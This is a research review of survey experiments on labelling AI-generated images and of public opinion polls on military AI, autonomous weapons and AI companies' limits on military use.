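Participants also took "AI-generated" as a sign that the content was false. In the second experiment, they rated this label as more helpful for judging whether a post was true than a label saying that the image could mislead people. Their suspicion was justified because every image in the experiments was misleading. But many AI images on real platforms are jokes, art or illustrations for true stories, and the experiments didn't test labels on those.

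### True stories with AI images

The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues filled this gap. Every participant saw the same 24 posts, six for each combination of image (real or AI-generated) and claim (true or false). One false post used an AI-generated image to show a mob of migrants storming a hospital in Birmingham, England. A true one paired an AI-generated image with the news that Lady Gaga would appear in the television series *Wednesday*.

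The researchers divided participants into three groups. The first saw no labels. The second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image and nothing else. In the third group, one in three AI images lacked a label and one in three real photographs had one by mistake. For each post, participants said whether they believed the claim.

| Type of post | How labels changed people's answers |
|---|---|
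| False claim, AI image | More often right |
| True claim, AI image | Less often right |
| False claim, real photograph | Less often right |
| True claim, real photograph | No clear change |

Participants appear to have used the label as a shortcut, doubting posts that had one and trusting posts that didn't. The label helped modestly when a false claim came with an AI image. People correctly rejected such claims 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. Most people could already tell that these posts were false, so there was little room for improvement.

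To measure whether labels made people better judges overall, the researchers used a statistic called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Here *H* is the share of true claims that a person believes and *FA* is the share of false claims they believe. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0, and people with higher values are better at telling the two apart.

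Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A person with the survey's average level of scepticism would believe about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them. The difference is tiny and barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The survey is better evidence that labels did not improve people's judgement than that they damaged it.

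*Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026) quotes Höltervennhoff as saying that labels make people "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". In the survey, though, people were no more likely overall to reject claims when there were labels. They became more cautious about labelled posts and less cautious about some unlabelled ones.

In this feed, unlike a real one, half of the claims were false, and participants knew that their task was to find them. The researchers also had to write many of the true claims, by changing the captions of misleading posts, because they couldn't find enough true stories with realistic AI images. If true stories rarely have such images in real life, the harm to them would be rare too.

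### Whether unlabelled images look more authentic

When some images are labeled as AI-generated, images without a label can look more genuine. This is called the implied authenticity effect. Researchers first noticed a similar effect with fact-checks. When a platform puts warnings on some false headlines, readers may assume that it has checked the others and found them true, which is known as the implied truth effect.

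*Implied Authenticity Effect*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested for this effect among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw twelve posts, six with genuine news photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. A control group saw no labels. For everyone else, three of the six AI images had a label, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for another. Participants rated how sure they were that the event in each image had happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

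Both labels lowered the rating of the images that carried them by about 0.09, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations. The text below the "Misleading" label also said that the post contained AI-generated media, so the experiment did not cleanly compare the two messages. The lack of a difference between the labels therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Wittenberg and colleagues' finding that stronger warnings tend to work better.

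Images without a label gained 0.019 on average, about a fifth of what the labelled images lost. Most of this came from genuine photographs, which gained 0.024. That seems harmless, since people became slightly more confident about events that had happened. Unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, which could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show whether the effect differs between real and AI images.

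By a rough calculation, the side effect on about five unlabelled fakes would cancel out the doubt that a label creates about one labelled fake. This assumes that unlabelled fakes gain 0.019, the average for all unlabelled images. With the smaller estimate of 0.011, it would take about eight. Labels could therefore do more harm than good on a platform that caught only a small fraction of its fakes, although people might also pay less attention to labels they rarely saw.

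Explaining the labelling policy to users may not solve the problem. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), research on credibility warnings found that unlabelled items still gained credibility after participants had learned how the policy worked. Labelling genuine content looks more promising. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a "Verified" label on true headlines counteracted the implied truth effect. YouTube has started adding a similar note, "captured with a camera", to videos whose metadata supports it.

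### How accuracy can fall across a whole feed

A label can work as intended on the posts that carry it and still leave people worse informed. Suppose, for example, that a feed has 100 posts, 60 true and 40 false, and that without labels people believe 60% of the true posts and 30% of the false ones.

The platform then asks users to label AI images. Honest users do, but half of the people who post false claims with AI images don't. A label lowers belief in a post by 10 percentage points, and belief in every unlabelled post rises by 4 points. A judgement counts as correct if someone believes a true post or rejects a false one.

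| Type of post | Number | Belief before | Belief after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, AI image, labelled | 10 | 30% | 20% | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| False, AI image, no label | 10 | 30% | 34% | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| False, real photograph | 20 | 30% | 34% | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| True, AI image, labelled | 20 | 60% | 50% | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| True, real photograph | 40 | 60% | 64% | 24.0 | 25.6 |
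| All posts | 100 | | | 64.0 | 63.4 |

Belief in labelled falsehoods falls by a third, but accuracy over the whole feed drops from 64% to 63.4%. The general rule is:

change in accuracy = d × (labelled false − labelled true) + s × (unlabelled true − unlabelled false)

Here *d* is how much a label lowers belief and *s* is how much having no label raises it. The bracketed terms are numbers of posts per 100. The example gives 0.10 × (10 − 20) + 0.04 × (40 − 30), or −0.6 points.

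Accuracy would rise to 64.8% if the platform labeled all 20 false posts that use AI images. The result also depends heavily on what is in the feed. Even with half of those labels missing, accuracy would rise to 65.5% if only 5 true posts used AI images and the other 55 used real photographs.

This also helps explain why the three experiments seem to disagree. Wittenberg and colleagues showed people only misleading AI images, so any label that lowered belief would help. In the German experiment, the AI images came from fact-checks and the photographs showed real events, a mix that also favours labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false posts for each kind of image. The formula predicts no change with that mix, and the researchers expected none if people were simply relying on the labels. Sensitivity instead fell slightly, because people became more likely to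 believe false claims with real photographs but no more likely to believe true ones.

Finding out which mix is closest to an ordinary person's feed requires measuring real feeds, and the answer will change as AI images become more common in honest posts.

### Trust in news outlets that label AI images

News organisations have another reason to hesitate, because a label on one picture might make readers distrust the whole outlet. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) asked 2,870 British adults to read a real article about protests in California from *The Conversation*, a news site that publishes articles by academics. The article came with either the original agency photograph or an AI-generated picture of the same scene, with or without a line stating the image's source. Readers could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter.

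| Image | Thought it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The label had no clear effect on demand for the newsletter, probably because many people missed or forgot it. A line under the picture identified it as AI-generated, but only about half of the readers said it was when the researchers asked later. Nearly as many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. The question had no "not sure" option, so many of these answers may have been guesses.

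Believing the picture was AI-generated seemed to matter more than whether it actually was. People who thought it was were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. This doesn't prove that the belief put them off, because people who already distrust the media may both suspect that pictures are fake and refuse newsletters.

The random assignment of labels provides better evidence. Readers who saw the labelled AI image rated the outlet's quality lower than those who saw the credited photograph. A further analysis looked only at the beliefs that the label had changed. It also found that thinking the image was AI-generated lowered people's opinion of the outlet, but its estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to show an effect.

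Some readers may conclude from a labelled picture that a machine also wrote the article, as one participant said. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study by Altay and Gilardi, in which people were sceptical of headlines with an AI label because they assumed that AI had done everything. An outlet that labels its AI pictures could therefore lose some trust to one that uses them without saying so. A label reading "AI-generated image, article written by a journalist" might reduce this loss of trust, but the British experiment didn't test one.

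### Whether people would still want labels

In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real social media platforms, and 13.5% did not. They gave these answers after judging the 24 posts and answering several questions about missing and mistaken labels. Most people in the focus groups also remained in favour after discussing labelling errors.

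This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring informed support, but participants didn't know how often labels had led them to the wrong answer, because the researchers hadn't yet analysed the data. Of those who saw labels, 58% thought the labels had influenced their decisions at least a little, and many probably assumed the influence was helpful.

Respondents in the Program for Public Consultation surveys still supported labels on deepfakes after hearing arguments against labelling. But they did not hear the arguments that labels could make people doubt true stories or believe unlabelled fakes more readily.

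A pollster could test this quite cheaply by giving half the sample a short summary of the experiments, including the benefits, before asking everyone Verasight's question. With 1,500 people, the test could detect a fall in support of about 5 points or more.

Support for labels might hold up well, because many people want them for reasons that have little to do with telling true from false. Some focus group participants wanted to tell artists' work apart from AI images, and the consumers who think film companies should always disclose their use of AI may feel they simply have a right to know. The side effects of labels on what people believe would give these supporters little reason to change their minds. But one participant was afraid that a misleading page would trick her grandmother. Someone with that worry might, after reading about the experiments, prefer a rule that makes platforms remove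 harmful fakes.

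## Which limits on military AI people support

The first polls on military AI covered only autonomous weapons, its most extreme form. Majorities in most countries opposed these weapons. Researchers have since asked about many other military uses, most of which people find acceptable, and about whether AI companies may set their own limits.

### Polls on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2020

In 2013 the American political scientist Charli Carpenter added questions about autonomous weapons to a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. Carpenter wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that 55% opposed the weapons, 26% favoured them and 18% were not sure. In response to a second question, 53% supported a new campaign to ban them.

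Respondents also explained their answers in their own words, and many who had chosen "not sure" were wary. One said they didn't know enough to have a full opinion but added, "It sounds like something I would oppose." Supporters most often said the weapons would protect American troops, yet people with military ties were more opposed than the general public. Carpenter found the most opposition among active-duty troops, though a sample of 1,000 Americans can't have included more than a few of them.

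Ipsos later ran three rounds of an international poll. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons, commissioned the second and third rounds. Ipsos' release on the first round, *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, names no sponsor.

| | January 2017 | Late 2018 | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 23 | 26 | 28 |
| Upper age limit | 64 | 64 | 74 |
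| Opposed | 56% | 61% | 61% |
| Supported | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| Not sure | 19% | 17% | 17% |

The 2020 figures come from Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, put opposition in 2020 at 62%.

Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention". It added that humans choose the targets of today's drones, then asked how people felt about using autonomous weapons in war. The description is clear about what the weapons would do, but the word "moral" may have made respondents think of moral objections, and the text doesn't mention any military advantage.

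The list of countries changed each time, but that does not seem to explain the rise from 56% to 61%. The 2018 round added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, and the average of the country figures in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) is still 61% without them.

However, China and Turkey account for about two of the five points. Opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey in less than two years, and fell by 10 in Russia. Swings that large may reflect who answered more than changing opinions, since the samples in all three countries lean towards wealthier people with good internet access. Human Rights Watch says that Ipsos slightly revised the question in 2018, but Ipsos says it used the same text in all three rounds.

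The apparent stability after 2018 is also a little uncertain, because Ipsos raised its age limit in 2020. The added older respondents probably pushed total opposition up slightly, since opposition that year ranged from 54% among people under 35 to 69% among those aged 50 to 74.

In 2020, 66% of opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% that the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% that they might malfunction (they could give more than one reason). Better engineering could reassure people who fear malfunctions, but not those with the moral objection, who make up about 40% of everyone surveyed (66% of the 61% who were opposed). India was the only country where a majority supported the weapons, at 56%.

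### Whether people also want a treaty

The campaign paid for a separate poll on whether people wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons, which is a different question from whether they opposed the weapons. In October 2019 YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their own country "should work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Human Rights Watch reported that 73% said yes, 13% said no and 14% were unsure or preferred not to answer. Support was lowest in Finland, at 60%, but 28% of Finns said they didn't know.

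Six of these countries had also been in the Ipsos poll the year before. On average, 67% of people there had opposed the use of the weapons, while 75% wanted their country to work for a ban. Italy had the largest gap, with 58% opposed to the weapons and 75% in favour of working for a ban. Germany was the only one of the six where fewer people favoured working for a ban (69%) than had opposed the weapons (72%).

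The firms use different panels, so small gaps between their results mean little, but a gap of 17 points suggests that some Italians who didn't oppose the weapons still supported their government seeking a ban. Agreeing to "work towards" a ban commits a country to very little, and an international ban would also restrain other armies. In 2025, the University of Maryland found that 74% of Americans favoured working for a treaty after hearing arguments on both sides.

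### Six military uses in nine countries

All these polls were about one kind of weapon, but Jungherr and colleagues asked about six uses of AI in their 2026 survey. Between 28 January and 2 March, Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers had preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their predictions and main analyses before collecting data. This makes it harder to present a chance finding as something they had expected.

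Respondents rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The figures below are simple averages of the nine country means, arranged by lethality and automation.

| | AI supports a human decision | AI recommends, a human approves | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not lethal** | Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes: 5.27 | Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat: 5.15 | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications: 5.10 |
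| **Lethal** | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes: 5.05 | Suggesting attack options during combat: 4.92 | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention: 4.51 |

All six averages are above 4, the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would be correct for a scale starting at 0.) From the least to the most automated use, the average rating falls by only 0.17 points for non-lethal uses, compared with 0.54 for lethal ones.

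Lethality lowers the rating by about 0.2 points in each of the first two columns and by 0.59 in the third, so people object to the combination of killing and full automation more than their reactions to each alone would suggest. Some of this difference could be due to the examples, since the researchers used only one for each combination.

People also disagreed most about the autonomous lethal system. In the United States, its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.97, compared with 1.58 for satellite images. Many Americans must therefore have given it very low or very high ratings, even though the average was a lukewarm 4.31.

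### Comparing the countries

The autonomous lethal system had the lowest rating in every country, though its rating was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

| | All six uses | Satellite images | Autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 5.50 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.40 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 5.30 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 5.19 | 4.65 |
| France | 4.97 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
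| United States | 4.88 | 5.22 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 5.33 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 5.08 | 3.89 |

Jungherr and colleagues advise caution in comparing these averages. If people in China tended to choose higher numbers on any scale, China would have a higher average than Britain even if people in both countries felt the same about military AI.

To check for this, the researchers built a statistical model in which one underlying attitude produces all six ratings. They then required parts of the model to be the same in every country and measured how much worse it fitted the answers. The fit was almost unchanged when each item had to reflect the attitude equally strongly in every country. Relationships can therefore be compared across countries, such as whether hawkish people are more supportive in both Germany and Taiwan.

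Comparing averages requires a stricter condition, called scalar invariance, which means that people with the same attitude give the same ratings wherever they live. Adding this requirement lowered the fit index by 0.015, more than the 0.010 researchers usually accept. When the model treated lethal and non-lethal uses as two separate attitudes, the drop was 0.009, just within the limit. The researchers therefore treat the country averages as approximate.

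Only about 5% of the variation in support is between countries, so nationality is a weak predictor of someone's view. Respondents also weren't told whose military was using the AI. Most people probably thought of their own country's, and some in China may have been reluctant to criticise it in a survey.

The share of "cannot assess" answers varied widely between countries, at 6.6% in China and 28.5% in France. Across the nine countries, about 12% of respondents rated none of the six uses. These people were more likely to reject lethal autonomy on principle and to see few benefits in AI, so the averages may slightly overstate public acceptance. The effect seems minor, because the overall average hardly changed when the researchers filled in the missing answers with statistical estimates.

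### Who accepts military AI

Jungherr and colleagues studied which broader beliefs people rely on when they judge military AI. They measured each belief with several statements. For example, they asked respondents whether they agreed that AI would help governments manage crises, that autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms, and that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests.

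A regression then estimated how ratings differ between people who differ in one of these views but share the same other views, age, gender, education and country. The table shows how many points ratings differ on the seven-point scale when people differ by one standard deviation in each view. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than 84% of people.

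| | All six uses | Autonomous lethal system only |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as beneficial to society | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Holds hawkish views on military force | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| Sees AI as risky | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Has confidence in the international order | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Rejects lethal autonomy on principle | −0.02 | −0.17 |

A favourable view of AI in general is by far the best predictor of support, even for the system that kills without human intervention. The benefits scale used to measure that view doesn't mention the military. This fits the idea that people who know little about military AI rely on their opinion of AI as a whole, although a survey taken at one time can't prove that one opinion causes the other.

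People who believe on principle that machines should never decide to kill show no clear difference from others in their support for the six uses taken together. They do rate the autonomous lethal system lower, according to an analysis the researchers added after seeing the main results. Their objection doesn't seem to extend to uses involving satellite images or evacuation routes.

Americans gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, yet they gave 4.31 to a machine that makes such decisions on its own. One likely reason is that the survey item describes a "defense system" on a battlefield, which may sound like protection against incoming attackers. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition.

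The researchers also suggest that the link with perceived risk may be positive because people who see AI as risky simply regard it as important, rather than because of strategic necessity. Many of these people may see great promise in AI too.

Another possibility is acquiescence, in this case a habit of choosing high numbers. The items on AI's risks, AI's benefits, the international order and military uses all run in the same direction, so this habit would raise scores on all of them. That could explain why support rose with perceived risk and with confidence in the international order, when the researchers had predicted it would fall with both. It could also hide a weak negative effect of principled opposition. Ipsos removed people who rushed or gave suspiciously uniform answers, but people with a milder preference for high numbers would pass those checks.

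Views of particular countries mattered less. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were somewhat more supportive of military AI, as were people in Britain and the US who trusted the United States. A six-point difference in trust, the full length of the scale, was associated with a difference of only 0.2 to 0.4 points in support.

### Whether the public wants military AI banned

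Campaigners read the Ipsos results as a demand for action. Mary Wareham, the coordinator of Stop Killer Robots, said after the 2018 poll that public sentiment was "hardening" against fully autonomous weapons and called for a treaty. The campaign's *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* describes public opinion as "in line with" the campaign's position. Amnesty International USA pointed out that more than half of respondents opposed the weapons even in Russia, China and the United States, which are among the countries developing them.

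Jungherr and colleagues conclude instead that public opinion is "conditionally permissive". They argue that the "killer robots" debate captures only part of what people think about military AI, and that public opposition will limit fully autonomous killing more than any other use.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are describing different things. The campaign wants to ban autonomous weapons, and its polls asked only about those. Neither its polls nor the nine-country survey supports the broader claim that people want all military AI banned. Gallup likewise found in 2025 that many Americans saw promise in using AI to detect threats and analyse intelligence.

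The two surveys do conflict on autonomous weapons. In 2018, 72% of Germans opposed their use, but in 2026 Germans gave an autonomous lethal system an average rating of 4.15, slightly on the favourable side. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came between the two surveys and may have changed some minds. The surveys also asked very different questions. Ipsos asked whether people supported or opposed a weapon that picks its own targets in war, while Jungherr and colleagues described a defence system and asked whether it was appropriate. Repeating the 2018 question today would help show how much opinion has changed.

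Acceptance of the other lethal uses also depends on the question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 randomly selected American adults in March 2026. In that poll, 51% opposed the military using AI "to select military targets" and 36% supported it. In the nine-country survey, Americans had rated AI that identifies possible targets for air strikes at 4.85, clearly above the middle of the scale.

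"Select" suggests that the machine makes the choice, whereas "identify potential targets" leaves room for a human to make it. Quinnipiac also polled about three weeks after the other survey ended, by which time reports had linked AI target selection to American air strikes on Iran, and its random sample included people who don't use the internet. Americans were split almost evenly on surveillance "for security purposes" (45% to 44%), so the poll doesn't show support for a ban on all military AI, but it does suggest that acceptance of AI in targeting is fragile.

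Younger Americans were more supportive than older ones in the 2017 Ipsos poll but less supportive in Quinnipiac's. In the Ipsos poll, 41% of Americans under 35 supported autonomous weapons, compared with 28% of those aged 50 to 64. In Quinnipiac's poll, 24% of Gen Z supported AI target selection, compared with 49% of baby boomers. Young Americans may have turned against military AI, or they may object more to this administration using it. Only 20% of Democrats supported AI target selection, compared with 56% of Republicans.

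Support for requiring a human decision is much less partisan. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, commissioned a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults and reported the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). In the survey, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans.

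Few people wanted to stop all work on autonomous weapons. When ITIF offered several options, 49% would research the weapons but not deploy them, 21% would develop and deploy them, and 13% opposed even research. A poll that counts only supporters and opponents would not show how many people favor research without deployment, the largest group here. In Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), for instance, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, though support rose if other countries were developing them.

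### Limits set by AI companies

An AI company can also use its terms of sale to restrict what armed forces do with its products. Such a limit covers only that company, which can drop it at any time, and the military can go to a competitor.

Limits on military AI became a public issue in early 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) recounts that in late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to give the military broader access to Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

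Several pollsters asked about the dispute within about two weeks. In ITIF's survey on 25 February, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. YouGov (2026) found a similar margin in early March, 44% to 25%, with more people undecided. Change Research gave 1,541 registered voters a third option, a compromise between the company and the military, and 23% chose it. Another 42% supported the company's right to decide, and 17% supported the military's right to use the technology regardless.

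More people sided with companies than with the military in all three polls, but in two of them fewer than half sided with companies. ITIF's question also mentioned bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would make restrictions sound more attractive. When ITIF asked whether companies had a responsibility to set limits, without mentioning the military's need for access, 67% said yes.

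Party differences grew as the questions moved from the principle to the dispute.

| | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision on lethal force (ITIF) | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses (ITIF) | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| AI companies should be able to restrict military use (YouGov) | 44% | 64% | 24% |
| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth (Change Research) | 47% | 78% | 14% |

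Timing may explain part of the change, because ITIF's survey came before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. Naming Hegseth probably mattered too, since it let people answer based on their feelings about the administration. Republicans and Democrats appear to agree on human control over lethal force but to disagree about whether a private company may insist on it.

People can support company limits without trusting AI companies. In ITIF's survey, 14% of respondents trusted AI companies most with decisions about AI, and 14% chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board was the top choice at 22%, while 25% were not sure. Some of Change Research's respondents wanted Congress to write the rules instead.

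People may have backed Anthropic because they liked its particular limits. A pollster could test this by reversing the roles, asking about a company that offers an autonomous weapon and a government that requires human approval of each strike. People who believe in a company's right to decide would probably back the company again, while those who care mainly about human control would probably back the government.

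The two limits in the dispute may not be equally popular either. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a Data for Progress poll of 1,251 likely voters. In it, 53% thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations, and 66% said the same about analysing citizens' personal data. Demand Progress campaigns against government surveillance, so the wording calls for some caution, but both figures come from the same poll. Questions that combine weapons with surveillance may therefore overstate support for company limits on weapons alone.

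In ITIF's poll, 56% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. Results can also depend on the choice of panel. EMI Research Solutions (2026), a survey sample company, asked people on several online panels whether AI firms should work with the government on defence technology. Overall, 31% were in favour, 32% against and 37% neutral, but support ranged from 22% on one panel to 42% on another. Differences between panels could easily explain the 9-point gap between the ITIF and YouGov results.

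## What changes opinion on autonomous weapons

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons use polls to make a legal argument as well as a political one. The Martens Clause, in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits means of warfare that go against the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite public opposition as evidence that autonomous weapons go against them. The legal argument is stronger if people oppose the weapons because they think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill than if they oppose them because they expect malfunctions.

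In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka call an objection contingent if better technology could answer it and non-contingent if it could not. Contingent objections are about outcomes, and non-contingent ones are moral. Someone who fears that a drone will mistake a farmer for a fighter has reason to reconsider once drones make fewer such mistakes than soldiers do, but no gain in accuracy answers the objection that only a human may decide to kill.

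### When other countries have the weapons

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology, asked Americans whether they favoured their country developing autonomous weapons that use AI. 48% were opposed and 39% in favour. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32% when people were asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first.

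Axios reports that the survey covered 3,128 adults and that strong support rose by 13 points, to 25%. Total support rose by 14 points, so the share who were somewhat in favour hardly changed. Thinking about foreign weapons therefore seems to have moved many people beyond reluctant acceptance.

The same people probably answered both questions in turn, so some of the shift may come from asking twice. It is also unclear what people assumed when they answered the first question. In the same survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. They may have been thinking of cyberattacks, but many probably already suspected that other countries were working on autonomous weapons. If so, the second question reminded them of a worry they already had.

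The supposition is also partly true already. Israel's Harpy is a flying bomb that, once launched, circles until it detects enemy radar and then dives onto it, all without further human input. The people who launched it can't call it back after it has found a match. A respondent who knew about the Harpy might have been unsure what "first" meant.

*AI on the Battlefield?* provides better evidence because it includes a randomised experiment within a survey of 2,500 Americans. Telling respondents that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for the weapons, whether those countries were rivals or allies. The researchers conclude that security concerns can override opposition to weapons that people otherwise regard as taboo.

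The result for allies complicates that conclusion. Few Americans expect Britain or France to attack them, so fear of an enemy can't easily explain why an ally's weapons would make them more supportive of American ones. They may worry about falling behind in general, or expect a rival to follow the ally. A weapon may also seem more respectable once friendly democracies are building it. In that case, American support might fall if allies renounced the weapons, though the experiment didn't test this.

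The same survey found more support for the weapons among people who liked AI in general, held militarist views, favoured American dominance or saw more competition from other countries. Similarly, in the nine-country survey, a favourable view of AI was the best predictor of support. These are correlations, and only the experiment shows that news about other countries can change opinion.

The Gallup question is worth asking again, because Americans have had another year of news about AI in war. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) describes a new round of the survey, with 3,152 adults in June 2026, but its summary covers AI use, trust and job training and gives no new figure for weapons.

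### The risk to civilians

Armies have already had accidents with automated weapons, such as when the Patriot air defence system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Psychologists have found that people forgive a human's mistake more readily than a machine's and often prefer a human expert to an algorithm that performs better. One might therefore expect people to keep opposing autonomous weapons even after learning that the weapons are accurate.

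Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 American adults from the online panel Prolific in June 2022. Participants imagined that the United States had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could attack with either of two drones. A remote human pilot would choose the target for one drone, and a computer program would choose it for the other. Participants read that the strike might kill civilians by mistake, then said which drone the commander should use.

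The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of about 200. The control group learned nothing more about the risk. The other four groups read figures, supposedly from earlier operations, on how often each drone led to civilians being mistaken for insurgents. The researchers kept these figures fairly low so that the strike wouldn't seem indiscriminate whichever drone the commander used.

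They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

In the control group, *p* was 7%, so the odds were 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.075. Among participants who read that the risks were equal, the odds were 2.01 times as high, or 0.151, which corresponds to 13%. The other groups' percentages in the table come from the same conversion, so all the percentages after the first are approximate.

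| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Odds compared with the row above | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n/a | 7% |
| The same for both drones | 2.01 times | 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 10.24 times | 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.24 times | 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy turned a small minority into a majority. Larger advantages had little further effect, and the last increase, from 61% to 66%, could easily be due to chance.

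The increase from 7% to 13% suggests that some people assume the autonomous drone is more dangerous unless they read otherwise. A separate survey of 300 Americans supports this. They read the control group's version of the story and guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of hitting the wrong target, compared with 37% for the piloted one. Those who thought the autonomous drone was less risky were more likely to choose it. But respondents had just estimated the risks, so they may have wanted their choices to match their estimates.

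Participants' own explanations are consistent with this. Most people in the control group who chose the piloted drone gave a reason to do with mistakes. One thought a real person "could probably better identify innocent civilians", and another didn't believe that AI was advanced enough yet.

The commander was going to attack the village in any case, and participants had to pick one of the two drones. The 61% figure therefore doesn't mean that most Americans would support autonomous weapons if they were more accurate. A pacifist could choose the autonomous drone because it would kill fewer civilians and still want a treaty banning such weapons. Few people in the ITIF survey described earlier wanted to deploy them.

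The experiment also took place before ChatGPT's release, when fewer people had used an AI system and seen what it gets right and wrong. The differences between groups are therefore more useful today than the starting point of 7%.

### Other countries and other enemies

Almost all the early experiments were American, and many used scenarios involving terrorists. People might accept a machine that kills members of Boko Haram but object to the same machine killing conscripts from a neighbouring state.

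In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the information about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was described as a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

People in all four countries responded to the risk similarly, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. The earlier American result therefore doesn't seem to depend on a particularly hated target or reflect an American habit of weighing costs and benefits.

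Overall support was higher in China than in the other three countries, as in the nine-country survey. Answering habits make country averages hard to compare, but they matter less for the effect of the risk information because they would raise reported support by about the same amount in every experimental group within a country.

### Who answers for a mistake

Critics of autonomous weapons also worry about a "responsibility gap". If a drone kills a wedding party, the officer who launched it may have been unable to foresee the attack, and nobody can put a computer program on trial. Some legal scholars reply that commanders and programmers would still be liable if they acted recklessly. The objection to a responsibility gap can be about outcomes or morality. Some people would be satisfied if someone were always held accountable for a mistake, while others think it unjust to punish an officer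 for an attack on a target the officer did not choose.

In the drone experiment, one group read that both drones were equally risky and that officers would be held responsible for any unlawful killing of civilians. These participants were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal.

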